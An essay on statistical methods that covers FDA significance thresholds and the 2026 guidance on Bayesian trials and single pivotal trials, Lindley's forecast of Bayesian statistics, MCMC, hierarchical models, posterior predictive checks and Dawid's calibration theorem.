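Drug regulators have mostly avoided stating priors by judging new drugs with a test that does not need them. Approving a drug is the kind of decision Wald described, and wrongly approving or wrongly rejecting one can do serious harm. Yet the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges most drugs by a test with a Type I error rate of 2.5 per cent, whatever disease they treat.

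### How 2.5 per cent became the standard

Until 1962 American law required companies to show only that a new drug was safe. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments, which also required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked. This evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA took the plural to mean at least two trials, a convention that Pharmacally's *One High-Quality Trial, Not Two* traces to these amendments.

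The law did not mention a significance level. Statisticians at the agency and in companies used the 5 per cent that Fisher had described as convenient. In 1998 ICH, an international body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, issued a guideline, E9, that gave 5 per cent as the conventional rate for a two-sided test and recommended half that for a one-sided test. The guideline also permitted Bayesian methods if the reasons for using them were clear and the conclusions robust. According to FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), frequentist trials "almost always" limit the one-sided rate to 2.5 per cent across all their main outcomes, usually with 80 or 90 per cent power.

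Requiring two trials instead of one reduces the chance of approving an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, according to *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) by Prasad and Makary, then two of the agency's most senior officials. A single trial would need an estimate 3.2 standard errors above zero, instead of 1.96, to be equally strict. Requiring two trials also makes effective drugs fail more often. If each trial has 90 per cent power, an effective drug passes both only 81 per cent of the time.

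### Error rates that would minimize harm

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked which error rates would do patients the least harm. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) give the details in an earlier version of the paper. They suppose that a drug either improves patients' average result by an eighth of a standard deviation, or does nothing for the disease and has side effects. Both cases are equally probable beforehand. If the trial has *n* patients in each group and *N* people have the disease, the expected harm is

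½ · [*Nh*₁*α* + *nh*₁] + ½ · [*Nh*₂*β* + *γnNh*₂],

where *α* and *β* are the Type I and Type II error rates, *h*₁ is the harm to each person who takes a useless drug, and *h*₂ is the harm to each person who goes without an effective one. The term *nh*₁ covers the trial patients who take a useless drug. The last term covers the delay to everyone else while the trial recruits, with *γ* set at 0.00004.

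Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated *h*₂ from American health statistics for 2010, on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death. For each disease, they added deaths to years lived with disability, which weight each patient by the severity of symptoms, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gave 0.07, which they used as *h*₁ for every drug. They found the trial size and threshold that minimized expected harm for each of 25 leading causes of death.

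| Disease | Severity, *h*₂ | Patients per group | Best Type I error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 98.5% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% | 98.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

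The best error rate was above 2.5 per cent for 20 of the 25 diseases. The published version gives best rates of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. For a trial of a given size, the best rule is to approve the drug when the likelihood ratio in its favour exceeds *h*₁/*h*₂. This threshold is about one tenth for pancreatic cancer, so the regulator should approve a drug even if the results are several times as probable from a useless drug as from an effective one.

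Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease the usual test would suit. A test with a 2.5 per cent error rate and 90 per cent power minimizes harm for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, which is much milder than any of the 25 diseases.

These figures depend heavily on the prior. If only one in five pancreatic cancer drugs that reached this stage worked, the best error rate for a trial of the same size would fall from 28 to about 14 per cent. If only about one in fifty worked, it would fall to 2.5 per cent. A regulator cannot treat the proportion that work as fixed, because companies decide which drugs to test, and they know how hard it is to win approval.

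### Companies that know more than the regulator

Tetenov, who had calculated the extreme losses needed to justify the usual test, built a defence of it on this point. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) treats approval as a game against companies instead of a game against Nature. Suppose a company knows that its drug is useless, but a trial would cost $50 million and approval would be worth $1 billion. If the Type I error rate is 10 per cent, the company can expect to earn $100 million from running the trial, so it goes ahead. If the rate is 2.5 per cent, it can expect only $25 million and stays away. In general, the test deters companies with useless drugs if

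*α* < (cost of the trial)/(value of approval to the company).

A harmful drug is even less likely to pass than a useless one, so its maker also does not seek approval, as long as approval is worth no more for the harmful drug.

This explains two features of hypothesis tests that are hard to justify with an ordinary loss function. A regulator can limit Type I errors before considering Type II errors, and can ignore how harmful a bad drug would be, because nobody submits bad drugs. In a game against Nature, a regulator could rule out expected harm only by rejecting every drug, but when companies respond to incentives, the regulator can do so and still approve good drugs. Tetenov proved that a one-sided test at the level where the two sides of the formula are equal is minimax, and that no other rule dominates it. A regulator with a prior would choose nearly the same test if almost all potential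 candidates were bad.

The argument supports a strict limit on Type I errors, but not necessarily 2.5 per cent. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) estimated the limit at about 15 per cent for an average late-stage trial, which implies that approval is worth about seven times what the trial costs. For 2.5 per cent to be right, approval would have to be worth 40 times the cost. Prasad and Makary put the cost of such a trial at $30 million to $150 million, so that would be $1.2 billion to $6 billion. The limit should also be stricter for a drug with a huge market than for one with few buyers, but the FDA usually applies the same rate to both.

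In later models, companies can be unsure whether their drugs work. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, study a company with a private prior. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Chen, Hossain and Chen (2025) look for the p-value threshold that best balances false positives and false negatives, taking into account that the threshold also affects which companies apply. They add that, as long as data are expensive, a good threshold discourages companies from adding data until something looks significant.

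The significance level may need to be stricter where researchers can repeat a study cheaply. Michaillat calculates from evidence in the social and medical sciences that a test should use about one fifth of the intended level to allow for such repetition, which would turn 2.5 per cent into 0.5 per cent. Arguments from incentives can therefore support error rates well above or well below the present one.

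They also expose a weakness in the decision analysis, which assumes that half of all candidate drugs work whatever error rate the FDA sets. If the FDA adopted an error rate of 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, companies would profit on average from testing a useless drug whenever approval was worth more than 3.6 times the cost of the trial. They would submit more useless drugs, and the assumption would soon be wrong. A better analysis would choose the error rate and predict the resulting mix of candidates together.

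### What keeps the rule in place

A regulator acts rationally by announcing a strict limit and keeping to it, since companies cannot respond to a limit they do not know. Habit and the difficulty of changing the limit better explain the particular number and its use for almost every disease.

The two-trial convention shows how durable such habits are. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a drug based on one trial with confirmatory evidence, and Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that the law has not required two trials since then. But two trials remained the official default until 2026. Prasad and Makary acknowledge that companies were still confused about when one trial would be enough, and cite research showing that defaults anchor institutions as well as individuals.

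A company that has spent $100 million on a trial has little reason to risk rejection by analysing it in an unfamiliar way. Reviewers also need training. In BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, an industry executive argues that only formal guidance would ensure that every reviewer is trained on the new policy and applies it consistently.

The conventional test also takes less work to defend. Any statistical package can run it, and neither side has to argue about a prior. In its draft, the FDA asks companies planning a Bayesian trial to justify the prior and simulate the design's performance, and warns them to allow time to reach agreement with the agency. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, adds that companies should supply documented code and details of their software. Eglovitch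 (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports companies' objection that adaptive designs, which change a trial's course in response to early results, also seemed to need more justification than ordinary ones.

The convention is locked in, in the sense that each company may be acting sensibly when it chooses the test that reviewers expect, even if another rule would be better for patients.

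### The 2026 guidance on Bayesian trials

In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on using Bayesian methods to draw a trial's main conclusion. The FDA said in its announcement that these methods could reduce the cost and length of drug development, and that publishing the draft fulfilled a commitment it had made in user-fee negotiations with the industry. None of these reasons concerns coherence. The draft describes a prior as information available before the study rather than as someone's belief. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) points out that companies already use such information to choose the size of an ordinary trial.

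Under the draft, a Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*,

where *d* is the true effect of the drug, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and *c* is the posterior probability required. The draft describes three ways to choose *a* and *c*:

- Calibrate them to the Type I error rate. For a trial meant to show that a drug is better than the control, *a* is zero, and the company finds the value of *c* that keeps the error rate at the usual 2.5 per cent.
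- Read the posterior directly. If the prior is an accurate summary of the earlier evidence, a posterior probability of 98 per cent means a 2 per cent chance that the drug is ineffective. The FDA and the company decide whether that is small enough.
- Minimize expected loss, counting the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one.

With a flat prior, calibration gives back the old test. Suppose the estimated effect is D, and its error is normal with standard error *s*. As with Savage's potato, the posterior is then normal around D, so

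Pr(*d* > 0) = Φ(D/*s*).

The posterior probability exceeds 0.975 exactly when D/*s* exceeds 1.96, which is also when the one-sided p-value, 1 − Φ(D/*s*), is below 0.025. The company reports a posterior probability, but the FDA approves and rejects the same drugs as before.

The choice between calibration and direct reading matters when the prior contains real information. Suppose an earlier trial, half the size of the new one, found an effect two of its own standard errors above zero. If the company uses that result as its prior and keeps *c* at 0.975, the new estimate needs to be only 0.99 standard errors above zero, and a useless drug would pass 16 per cent of the time. Raising *c* to 0.997 would bring this back to 2.5 per cent, but the new estimate would then have to exceed 1.96 standard errors, the same threshold as without the earlier trial. The draft accepts that the usual error rate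 may be inappropriate when a trial borrows earlier data.

The statistician Frank Harrell, who advises the FDA's drug centre, objects to error-rate calibration more generally. In *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, he stresses that *α* is not the probability that an approval is a mistake. He is right, but that probability depends on the prior, and the company proposing the prior wants its drug approved. The draft therefore tells companies to fix the prior in advance and show they have not picked only the most favourable studies.

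The FDA had already accepted borrowed data when it approved REBYOTA in 2022. REBYOTA is made from donated stool and helps prevent repeated infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. The main analysis of its final trial used a Bayesian model that included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial. Companies have also used results from adults to support diabetes drugs for children. According to the draft, adult data given full weight would often meet the success criterion before any child had been treated, so companies usually have to give them less weight.

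Minimizing expected loss is the method closest to the work of Wald and Savage, but the draft does not suggest any values for the losses. In the simple case where a drug either works or is useless, the regulator should approve it when the probability that it works exceeds *h*₁/(*h*₁ + *h*₂), where *h*₁ is the harm of approving a useless drug and *h*₂ is the harm of rejecting an effective one. A threshold of 0.975 is best if *h*₁ is 39 times *h*₂. Montazerhodjat and Lo's estimates of harm imply thresholds of 0.09 for pancreatic cancer and 0.58 for prostate cancer.

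The FDA's device centre, to which the 2026 draft does not apply, accepted Bayesian trials much earlier. Montazerhodjat and Lo wrote in 2015 that such trials were already used extensively there, and attributed this to the centre's support and the use of hard evidence to form priors. But Wilson and Mortillo say in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* that the device centre has recently seemed more comfortable with Bayesian designs that also control the Type I error rate.

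### One trial instead of two

In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced that the FDA's new default would be one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results for a related disease. This was the largest change that year, and it had little to do with Bayesian methods. Many approvals already rested on a single trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new drugs most often had one supporting study.

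By the officials' figures, moving from two trials to one makes an inert drug about 40 times as likely to pass. In Tetenov's model, it also weakens the deterrent against testing useless drugs. If a company runs its second trial only after the first succeeds, testing a useless drug under the two-trial rule is profitable only when approval is worth more than about 1,600 times the cost of a trial. Under the one-trial rule, the threshold is 40 times. The confirmatory evidence has to make up the difference, but the FDA has not set an error rate for it. Prasad and Makary argue that modern biology makes inert candidates less common. This is an argument about the prior probability that a drug is inert, but they do not state one.

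Former FDA officials criticized how the agency developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). In June the agency included the policy in revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, which would replace its 1998 guidance. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* notes that the confirmatory evidence a company needs may depend on how strong its single trial is. McGuireWoods points out that the law has not changed.

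The Bayesian guidance was also still a draft after June, according to Pharma Now's *FDA Launches Guidance Snapshot Pilot*, and there is no sign that the FDA had finalised either document by December 2026. The same is true of E20, the international guideline on adaptive designs, which ICH released for consultation in June 2025. Most companies planning a conventional trial therefore still use the 2.5 per cent level, but they may now need to pass the test only once.

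## Lindley's 1975 forecast of a Bayesian century and its outcome

Dennis Lindley expected statisticians to have given up significance tests by now, including the kind drug regulators still use. In *The Future of Statistics: A Bayesian 21st Century* (Lindley, 1975), based on a conference talk, he declared that the only good statistics is Bayesian statistics. He had planned to put Orwell's 1984 in the title, but chose a later date because de Finetti had suggested 2020, the year people usually quote. Lindley wished the change could come sooner. He proposed that statisticians stop research for two years and spend one on each volume of de Finetti's *Theory of Probability*.

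### What Lindley predicted

Lindley's main argument was that anyone who accepts axioms like Savage's must assign probabilities to unknown quantities and obey the likelihood principle. Almost all standard techniques violate that principle, so he concluded that they can all produce nonsense. For example, suppose each item has probability *p* of being defective, and an inspector who finds *r* = 1 defective item among *n* = 20 wants to estimate *p*², the chance that two items are both defective. The standard unbiased estimate is *r*(*r* − 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1)), which is zero, even though *p* cannot be zero because he has seen a defective item.

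He also argued that Bayesian methods work better in practice. After *r* successes in *n* trials, the Bayesian probability of another success is (*r* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* describe what you knew beforehand. Lindley would set both to 2 for a drawing pin and to 100 for a coin. After 7 successes in 10 tosses, the Bayesian probability of another success is 64 per cent for the pin and 51 per cent for the coin, whereas the usual estimate is 70 per cent for both.

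Much of the talk is advice to statisticians, but it contains four claims that can be checked separately:

- Bayesian methods would spread widely, including to courts and medical diagnosis.
- Significance tests, confidence intervals and all other methods that violate the likelihood principle would disappear. Lindley said to "let them die" and to teach them only as history.
- People would change their methods because the Bayesian system is coherent and because it works.
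- They would state their utilities. Lindley even wanted courts to set fines in units of utility, so that a rich man would pay more than a student for the same parking offence.

The American statistician Herbert Robbins, speaking at the same conference, compared Lindley's attitude to burning every book except the Koran. Robbins doubted that Lindley's prediction had a high probability "except in his personal sense".

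### Efron's four objections

In 1977 Lindley made his case to Nordic statisticians in Ystad, Sweden. Arjas (2011) reports in *On Future Directions in Statistical Methodologies* that the argument from coherence had little effect on those who discussed it, and that one asked why Bayesians showed so much missionary zeal. In the published lectures, Lindley conceded that Bayesians lacked workable procedures. He wrote that scientists would not adopt the new ideas until they could analyse a simple table as easily coherently as incoherently.

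In 1986 Bradley Efron, who had used shrinkage to predict batting averages, published an article called "Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?" He gave four reasons:

- Fisher's methods were easy to use and gave answers almost automatically.
- Frequentists paid more attention to building a model before drawing conclusions from it.
- They could solve one part of a complicated problem separately. For example, the average income in a random sample of households is an unbiased estimate of the population's average, and nobody needs a prior for how incomes are distributed.
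- They had claimed the high ground of scientific objectivity.

Efron thought Bayesians could overcome all four obstacles, but only with much more work.

In a published reply to Efron, quoted in the blog post *The Efron transition?* (2017), Lindley said that most statisticians knew only "a parody of the Bayesian argument", which added a woolly prior to their usual methods. He also mocked one of Efron's examples for being full of Greek letters.

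The joke had a serious point. Lindley later explained that it is ridiculous to think about a prior for *θ*, but sensible to ask someone's opinion about the likely effect of a treatment. This helps with choosing a prior but does not answer Efron's point about ease of use, because someone with a clear opinion still had to calculate the posterior.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

The hard part of using Bayes's theorem is the rescaling, which requires summing over every possible combination of parameter values. With ten parameters and 100 values of each, there are 10²⁰ combinations. Bayesians therefore often had to rely on approximations or choose models they could solve by algebra.

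Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this sum by drawing a sample from the posterior. Nicholas Metropolis and four colleagues at Los Alamos published the basic method in 1953 for a problem in physics. In a Bayesian problem with a prior *π*, it works as follows:

1. From the current value *θ*, take a random step to a proposed value *θ*′. Steps of the same size up and down must be equally probable.
2. Calculate *r* = *π*(*θ*′) · Pr(*x* | *θ*′) / [*π*(*θ*) · Pr(*x* | *θ*)].
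3. If *r* is at least 1, move to *θ*′. Otherwise move with probability *r* and stay put with probability 1 − *r*. Record the resulting value and repeat.

The total that was hard to calculate cancels out of *r*. Suppose the inspector has a flat prior and finds 4 defective items in 20. At *p* = 0.2, he accepts a proposed move to 0.3 about 60 per cent of the time, because the likelihood is 0.218 at 0.2 and 0.130 at 0.3. He always accepts the reverse move. Moves in the two directions balance only if he is near 0.2 about 1.7 times as often as near 0.3, which is the ratio of their posterior probabilities. In a long run, about 95 per cent of his recorded values will be above 0.1, and this share estimates the probability that the batch breaks the contract. He has to check that the run was long enough, because each value depends on the one before.

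Statisticians paid little attention to the method until 1990, when Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith showed that a version called the Gibbs sampler could handle many ordinary statistical models. The sampler redraws one parameter at a time from its distribution given the data and the current values of the others. Smith had been Lindley's doctoral student, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics obituary of Lindley.

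Software then made the method available to people who could not program a sampler. Statisticians in Cambridge began developing BUGS in 1989. Its users describe a model, and the program works out how to sample from it. Stan, released in 2012, uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant values that are still likely to be accepted, which saves time when there are many parameters. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and his colleagues built JASP, a free program with menus that also runs frequentist tests, to make Bayesian inference mainstream (Wagenmakers, 2025).

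Wasserman (2008), in a commentary also called *Why isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, credited Markov chain Monte Carlo with making Bayesian applications common. He added that frequentist thinking still dominated statistics, although machine learning seemed more Bayesian.

### Hierarchical models and partial pooling

The new methods were especially useful for hierarchical models, which Lindley and Smith had developed for regression in 1972. Suppose an education department wants to compare schools by their pupils' test scores. Scores within a school have a standard deviation *σ* of 15 points, and the schools' true averages vary around 100 with a standard deviation *τ* of 5. If the department considers the schools exchangeable and both distributions are normal, its best estimate for a school with *n* tested pupils is

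*w* · (the school's average) + (1 − *w*) · 100, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²).

| Pupils tested | School's average | Weight *w* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 10% | 101.2 |
| 9 | 112 | 50% | 106.0 |
| 81 | 112 | 90% | 110.8 |

This is called partial pooling because it lies between analysing each school separately and treating them all as one. As in empirical Bayes, the department can estimate *τ* and the overall average from the data. Small schools no longer fill the top and bottom of the ranking by luck, and the department can see this benefit without having an opinion about Savage's axioms.

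Exchangeability gives some practical guidance on which means to combine. Lindley pointed out in 1975 that Stein's formula gives none. Someone studying hogs in Montana could add data on butterflies in Brazil, and the estimates for the hogs would change. A Bayesian would refuse to combine them because hogs are not exchangeable with butterflies.

The early users of hierarchical models did not always choose priors to express their beliefs. Lindley's first estimates for different groups could shrink so close together that they were almost identical. The statistician Thomas Leonard (2021) recalls that Paul Jackson dealt with this in 1971 by taking a number in the prior that was supposed to be negligibly small and making it just large enough to keep the estimates comfortably apart.

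Some fields had adopted similar formulas without using the axioms. Lindley noted that insurers and educational testers had combined general experience with individual results since the 1920s, before de Finetti published his theory. He considered the Kalman filter the most important Bayesian advance of recent years. Electrical engineers use it to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

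### Scoring the forecast

Lindley was largely right that Bayesian methods would spread. They were still rare in the late 1990s, when Moore's *Bayes for Beginners?* (1997) cited surveys suggesting that people made little use of them. John Kruschke found only 42 Bayesian articles in 15 journals of organizational science between 2001 and 2010. The newest large count, *A Methodological Metamorphosis* by Julius Pfadt and colleagues, covers 15,634 empirical articles published in six leading psychology journals between 2004 and 2024. People coded half of the articles, and a language model helped to code the rest. In 2024, 26 per cent of articles reported a Bayesian analysis. Other fields may differ, but Arjas describes wide use in genetics, medicine and image analysis by 2011.

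The older methods remained in use. In 2018 Wagenmakers and colleagues wrote that almost every published article in psychology supported its claims with p-values. The 26 per cent of articles that reported a Bayesian analysis includes any that also reported p-values.

Teaching changed slowly too. Lindley had said that elementary textbooks should be Bayesian throughout, rather than add a chapter on Bayesian statistics. Moore thought it was too early to teach Bayesian statistics in a first course at all, because beginners find conditional probability confusing and Bayesians had not agreed on standard methods. Arjas complained in 2011 that most introductory textbooks still described parameters as "fixed but unknown", which suggests to students that parameters cannot have probabilities.

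Lindley's prediction about utilities failed almost completely. He held that the only purpose of an inference was its potential use in a decision. Wagenmakers, one of the most committed Bayesians in psychology, also argues from coherence, but he considers it an error to turn a scientific inference into a decision problem. Even the FDA's 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials does not specify the losses.

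People's reasons for adopting Bayesian methods are harder to judge. Use of the methods grew rapidly after Gelfand and Smith's paper, which appeared 36 years after Savage published his axioms. Efron wrote in 2015 that default priors dominated Bayesian applications, driven by the popularity of Markov chain Monte Carlo (quoted in McKinney, 2015, *On Efron's "Frequentist Accuracy of Bayesian Estimates"*). Someone who accepted Savage's theory would use a default prior only where it came close to their own opinion.

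Psychologists who recommend Bayesian methods usually give a different reason. According to Wong and colleagues (2022), these psychologists say that researchers want the probability that a hypothesis is true given the data, which a p-value does not provide. But many psychologists report only a Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds on a hypothesis. The same factor can leave one hypothesis probable and another very improbable, as in Goldstein's comparison of tea tasting with ESP. In *Diagnosing the misuse of the Bayes factor in applied research*, Tendeiro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 articles and found that applied psychologists often misuse Bayes factors.

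In *Bayesianism*, De Finetti (1974) had already distinguished the Bayesian standpoint from Bayesian techniques and observed that published applications of the two barely overlapped. He thought that the techniques, when used with standard models and priors, were no more trustworthy than any other tool. Since then, mainly the techniques have spread. In *The Philosophy of Statistics*, Lindley (2000) praised the quality of the papers at a 1998 Bayesian conference but complained that many participants did not seem to appreciate the philosophy fully.

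Computation and convenience therefore explain the growth of Bayesian methods better than the coherence argument does. Lindley was partly right about this too, since he wrote in 1990 that practical usefulness would eventually establish the Bayesian view.

Efron made a more accurate forecast. In his 2005 presidential address to the American Statistical Association, *Bayesians, Frequentists, and Scientists*, he predicted that huge data sets would lead to new methods combining Bayesian and frequentist ideas. He later described a similar combination in his own work, using Bayesian methods when he has genuine prior information and empirical Bayes when there are many parallel cases. When he has to use an uninformative prior, he checks the results, usually by frequentist methods.

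### Evidence that would favour Lindley's explanation

The timing does not rule out Lindley's explanation, because many statisticians may have found the coherence argument convincing before 1990 but been unable to act on it until the software arrived. Argument certainly persuaded some leading Bayesians. Lindley began by trying to put Fisher's methods on a logical basis, but gave up those methods because of the likelihood principle and a growing list of counter-examples, as he recalls in a passage quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part V)*.

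If researchers adopted Bayesian software mainly for coherence, they would be expected to stop reporting p-values, since the likelihood principle rules them out. They would also state their own priors where these differed from the defaults, and keep using Bayesian methods even where a frequentist method was just as quick. A survey could count how many do each.

Success stories are weaker evidence, whichever explanation they seem to support. Gelman warned in 2010 that people often credit a good statistician's results to the method or philosophy instead of the statistician's skill. A better test would be to teach the axioms to one randomly chosen group of researchers and only the software to another, then compare their published analyses a few years later.

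## Checking and rejecting models in Bayesian practice, from 1980 to today

After calculating a posterior, many researchers who use Bayesian software check whether the model fits the data, and if it fits badly, they replace it with one they had not considered. Savage's theory does not include this step.

Bayesians need to check their models because Bayes's theorem only moves probability among hypotheses already listed. Suppose a statistician is sure that a coin lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. She tosses it 100 times and gets 55 heads. Each head multiplies the odds on 80 per cent by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so she ends with odds of 4^10, or about a million to one, on 80 per cent. But a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time would give 55 heads or fewer less than once in 10 million such experiments. The coin is probably close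 to fair, which she had ruled out. With an exactly fair coin, she would reach odds at least this extreme, in one direction or the other, 37 per cent of the time. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use these two hypotheses to show how a Bayesian can become strongly convinced of one when both are equally wrong.

### Predictive checks

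The British statistician George Box argued in 1980 that scientists need Bayes's theorem to estimate parameters and significance tests to criticize models. A prior and a likelihood together give a probability for every possible data set,

Pr(*x*) = ∫ Pr(*x* | *θ*) · π(*θ*) d*θ*.

If the real data fall far out in the tail of this distribution, something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or both. In 1984 the American statistician Donald Rubin proposed simulating new data from the posterior instead of the prior. Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern developed this into a general method in 1996, now called the posterior predictive check:

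1. Choose a number T(*x*), calculated from the data, that would reveal a particular fault in the model.
2. Draw a value of *θ* from the posterior.
3. Simulate a data set of the same size as the real one, using that value, and calculate T for it.
4. Repeat the last two steps thousands of times.
5. Find how often the simulated T is at least as large as the real one. This proportion is the posterior predictive p-value.

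For example, an engineer counts last year's accidents at 50 road junctions and finds a mean of 3 per junction and a variance of 9. She uses a Poisson model, the standard model for counts of rare events, with the same accident rate at every junction. With a flat prior, her posterior for the rate has a mean of 3.02 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

This posterior depends only on the total number of accidents, 150, so it would be the same whether the variance of the data were 3 or 30. But the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so she chooses the ratio of variance to mean as T. In the simulated data sets, this ratio is close to 1, give or take 0.2. In the real data it is 3, and fewer than one in a million simulated sets would have a ratio that high.

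The size of the ratio also suggests that some junctions are more dangerous than others, so she switches to a negative binomial model, in which each junction has its own rate. Her standard deviation for the average rate rises to 0.42, and the number of junctions she expects to have no accidents in a year rises from about 3 to about 10.

Box's version is better at detecting a bad prior. Suppose the engineer had expected about 10 accidents per junction, give or take 2, and the average was 3. Box's check would put that average 3.4 standard deviations too low. A check against the posterior would put it less than one standard deviation too low, because the posterior has already mostly adjusted to the data.

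### Conflicts with coherence

The engineer's change of model does not follow from Bayes's theorem. She had given the negative binomial model no prior probability, and no data can raise a probability of zero. In Savage's theory, she would have had a probability for it from the start.

She has also used the data twice, to fit the model and then to test it. If she had chosen the average as T, the Poisson model would have passed easily, because the posterior had already centred the simulated averages near the real one. Even with better choices of T, using the data twice tends to pull p-values towards one half, so the check can miss real faults.

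The p-value is also a tail area. It includes the probability of ratios above 3, which nobody observed, so using it to judge the model violates the likelihood principle. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) reply in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that the p-value is a valid posterior probability within the model, since it describes what new data would look like. They are right, but expected utility theory has no rule requiring the engineer to abandon a model when this probability is small.

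### Bayesian practice as conjecture and test

Gelman and the statistician Cosma Shalizi do not regard these conflicts as faults in the check. They think Bayesian methods are good but the usual philosophy behind them, in which scientists learn by updating the probabilities of competing theories, is wrong. They argue that in social science every model is known to be false from the outset, so most statisticians' honest prior probability that their model contains the truth is 0, while the Bayesian calculation assumes it is 1.

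They prefer the philosopher Karl Popper's account, in which scientists propose bold theories and try to refute them. On this view, a Bayesian model is a conjecture, the posterior is deduced from it, and a predictive check is an attempt to refute it. They also draw on Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that would very probably have revealed an error if there were one. For the junctions, the ratio of variance to mean severely tests whether the rates are equal, but the average does not. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls it intriguing that Gelman sees his Bayesian philosophy this way, given that Mayo and Shalizi both prefer non-Bayesian methods.

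Gelman took his examples from his own research. In a study of American voting, his group first assumed that income had the same effect on votes in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that it did not. They let the effect vary and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. In another study, a graph led Gelman and a colleague to drop the usual assumption that redrawing electoral districts shifts every result by the same amount. They then found that redrawing mainly reduced partisan bias rather than helping either party. Gelman and his colleagues reached these conclusions without calculating the probability that any of the models was true.

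In this view, the prior is one more assumption to test, and it need not be anyone's belief. Mayo (2013), in *Does statistics have an ontology?*, objects that testing a prior is hard to understand unless its users say what the prior stands for. Her objection is weaker for the junctions than for a single constant of nature. The distribution of the junctions' rates describes 50 real places, and the engineer can compare it with their records, whereas a constant has only one value to compare with the prior.

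### Replies from defenders of coherence

One reply is that the engineer should have started with a larger model. Lindley repeated Savage's advice that a model should be as big as an elephant, and recommended the largest model one's computer can handle. The negative binomial model includes the Poisson as the limiting case in which all junctions are equally dangerous. If she had started with it, she would have moved away from equal rates by applying Bayes's theorem, without any separate check.

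But she might have overlooked that neighbouring junctions resemble each other, or that the police in one town record only serious accidents. Gelman and Shalizi say that however many models they think of, there are always others they had not thought of. Setting aside some probability for "none of the above" does not solve this, because applying Bayes's theorem requires the probability of the data under each model, and nobody can say what that is for an unspecified model.

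Lindley also denied that anyone can reject a model without a better one to replace it. He compared doing so to refusing to vote because every candidate is bad, when one should choose the least bad. Gelman and Shalizi cite Newtonian physics as a counterexample, since physicists knew by 1900 that it had serious problems, before relativity or quantum mechanics existed. Both points seem right, because physicists kept using Newton's laws while they looked for something better. A check is valuable because it helps researchers see where to look, even if they have to keep the old model for now.

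Another reply is that checking is reconsideration before the formal analysis begins. Lindley thought that plotting and exploring the data was an essential part of building a model. An analyst who notices long runs in a sequence of zeros and ones can ask what probability they would have given such dependence beforehand, and add it to the model if they can think of a good reason for it. Goldstein similarly remarked that analysts think of new arguments as they work.

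The British statistician I. J. Good argued that a rational person should take into account the time and effort that thinking takes. Listing every way in which accident counts might depart from a Poisson model could take the engineer months, whereas a check takes minutes and shows whether a larger model is worth building. This is a sensible defence of her behaviour, but it does not restore coherence, because she still has to decide when to stop thinking without a complete set of probabilities.

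### Dawid's calibration theorem

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which he gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's result before making the next forecast must be certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run.

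Let *Y*ᵢ be 1 if it rains on day *i* and 0 if not, and let *f*ᵢ be the forecaster's probability of rain, stated the day before. Someone selects days for a test by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knows when he makes each forecast. If the test goes on for ever, then by the forecaster's own probabilities it is certain that

(proportion of selected days with rain) − (average forecast for those days) → 0.

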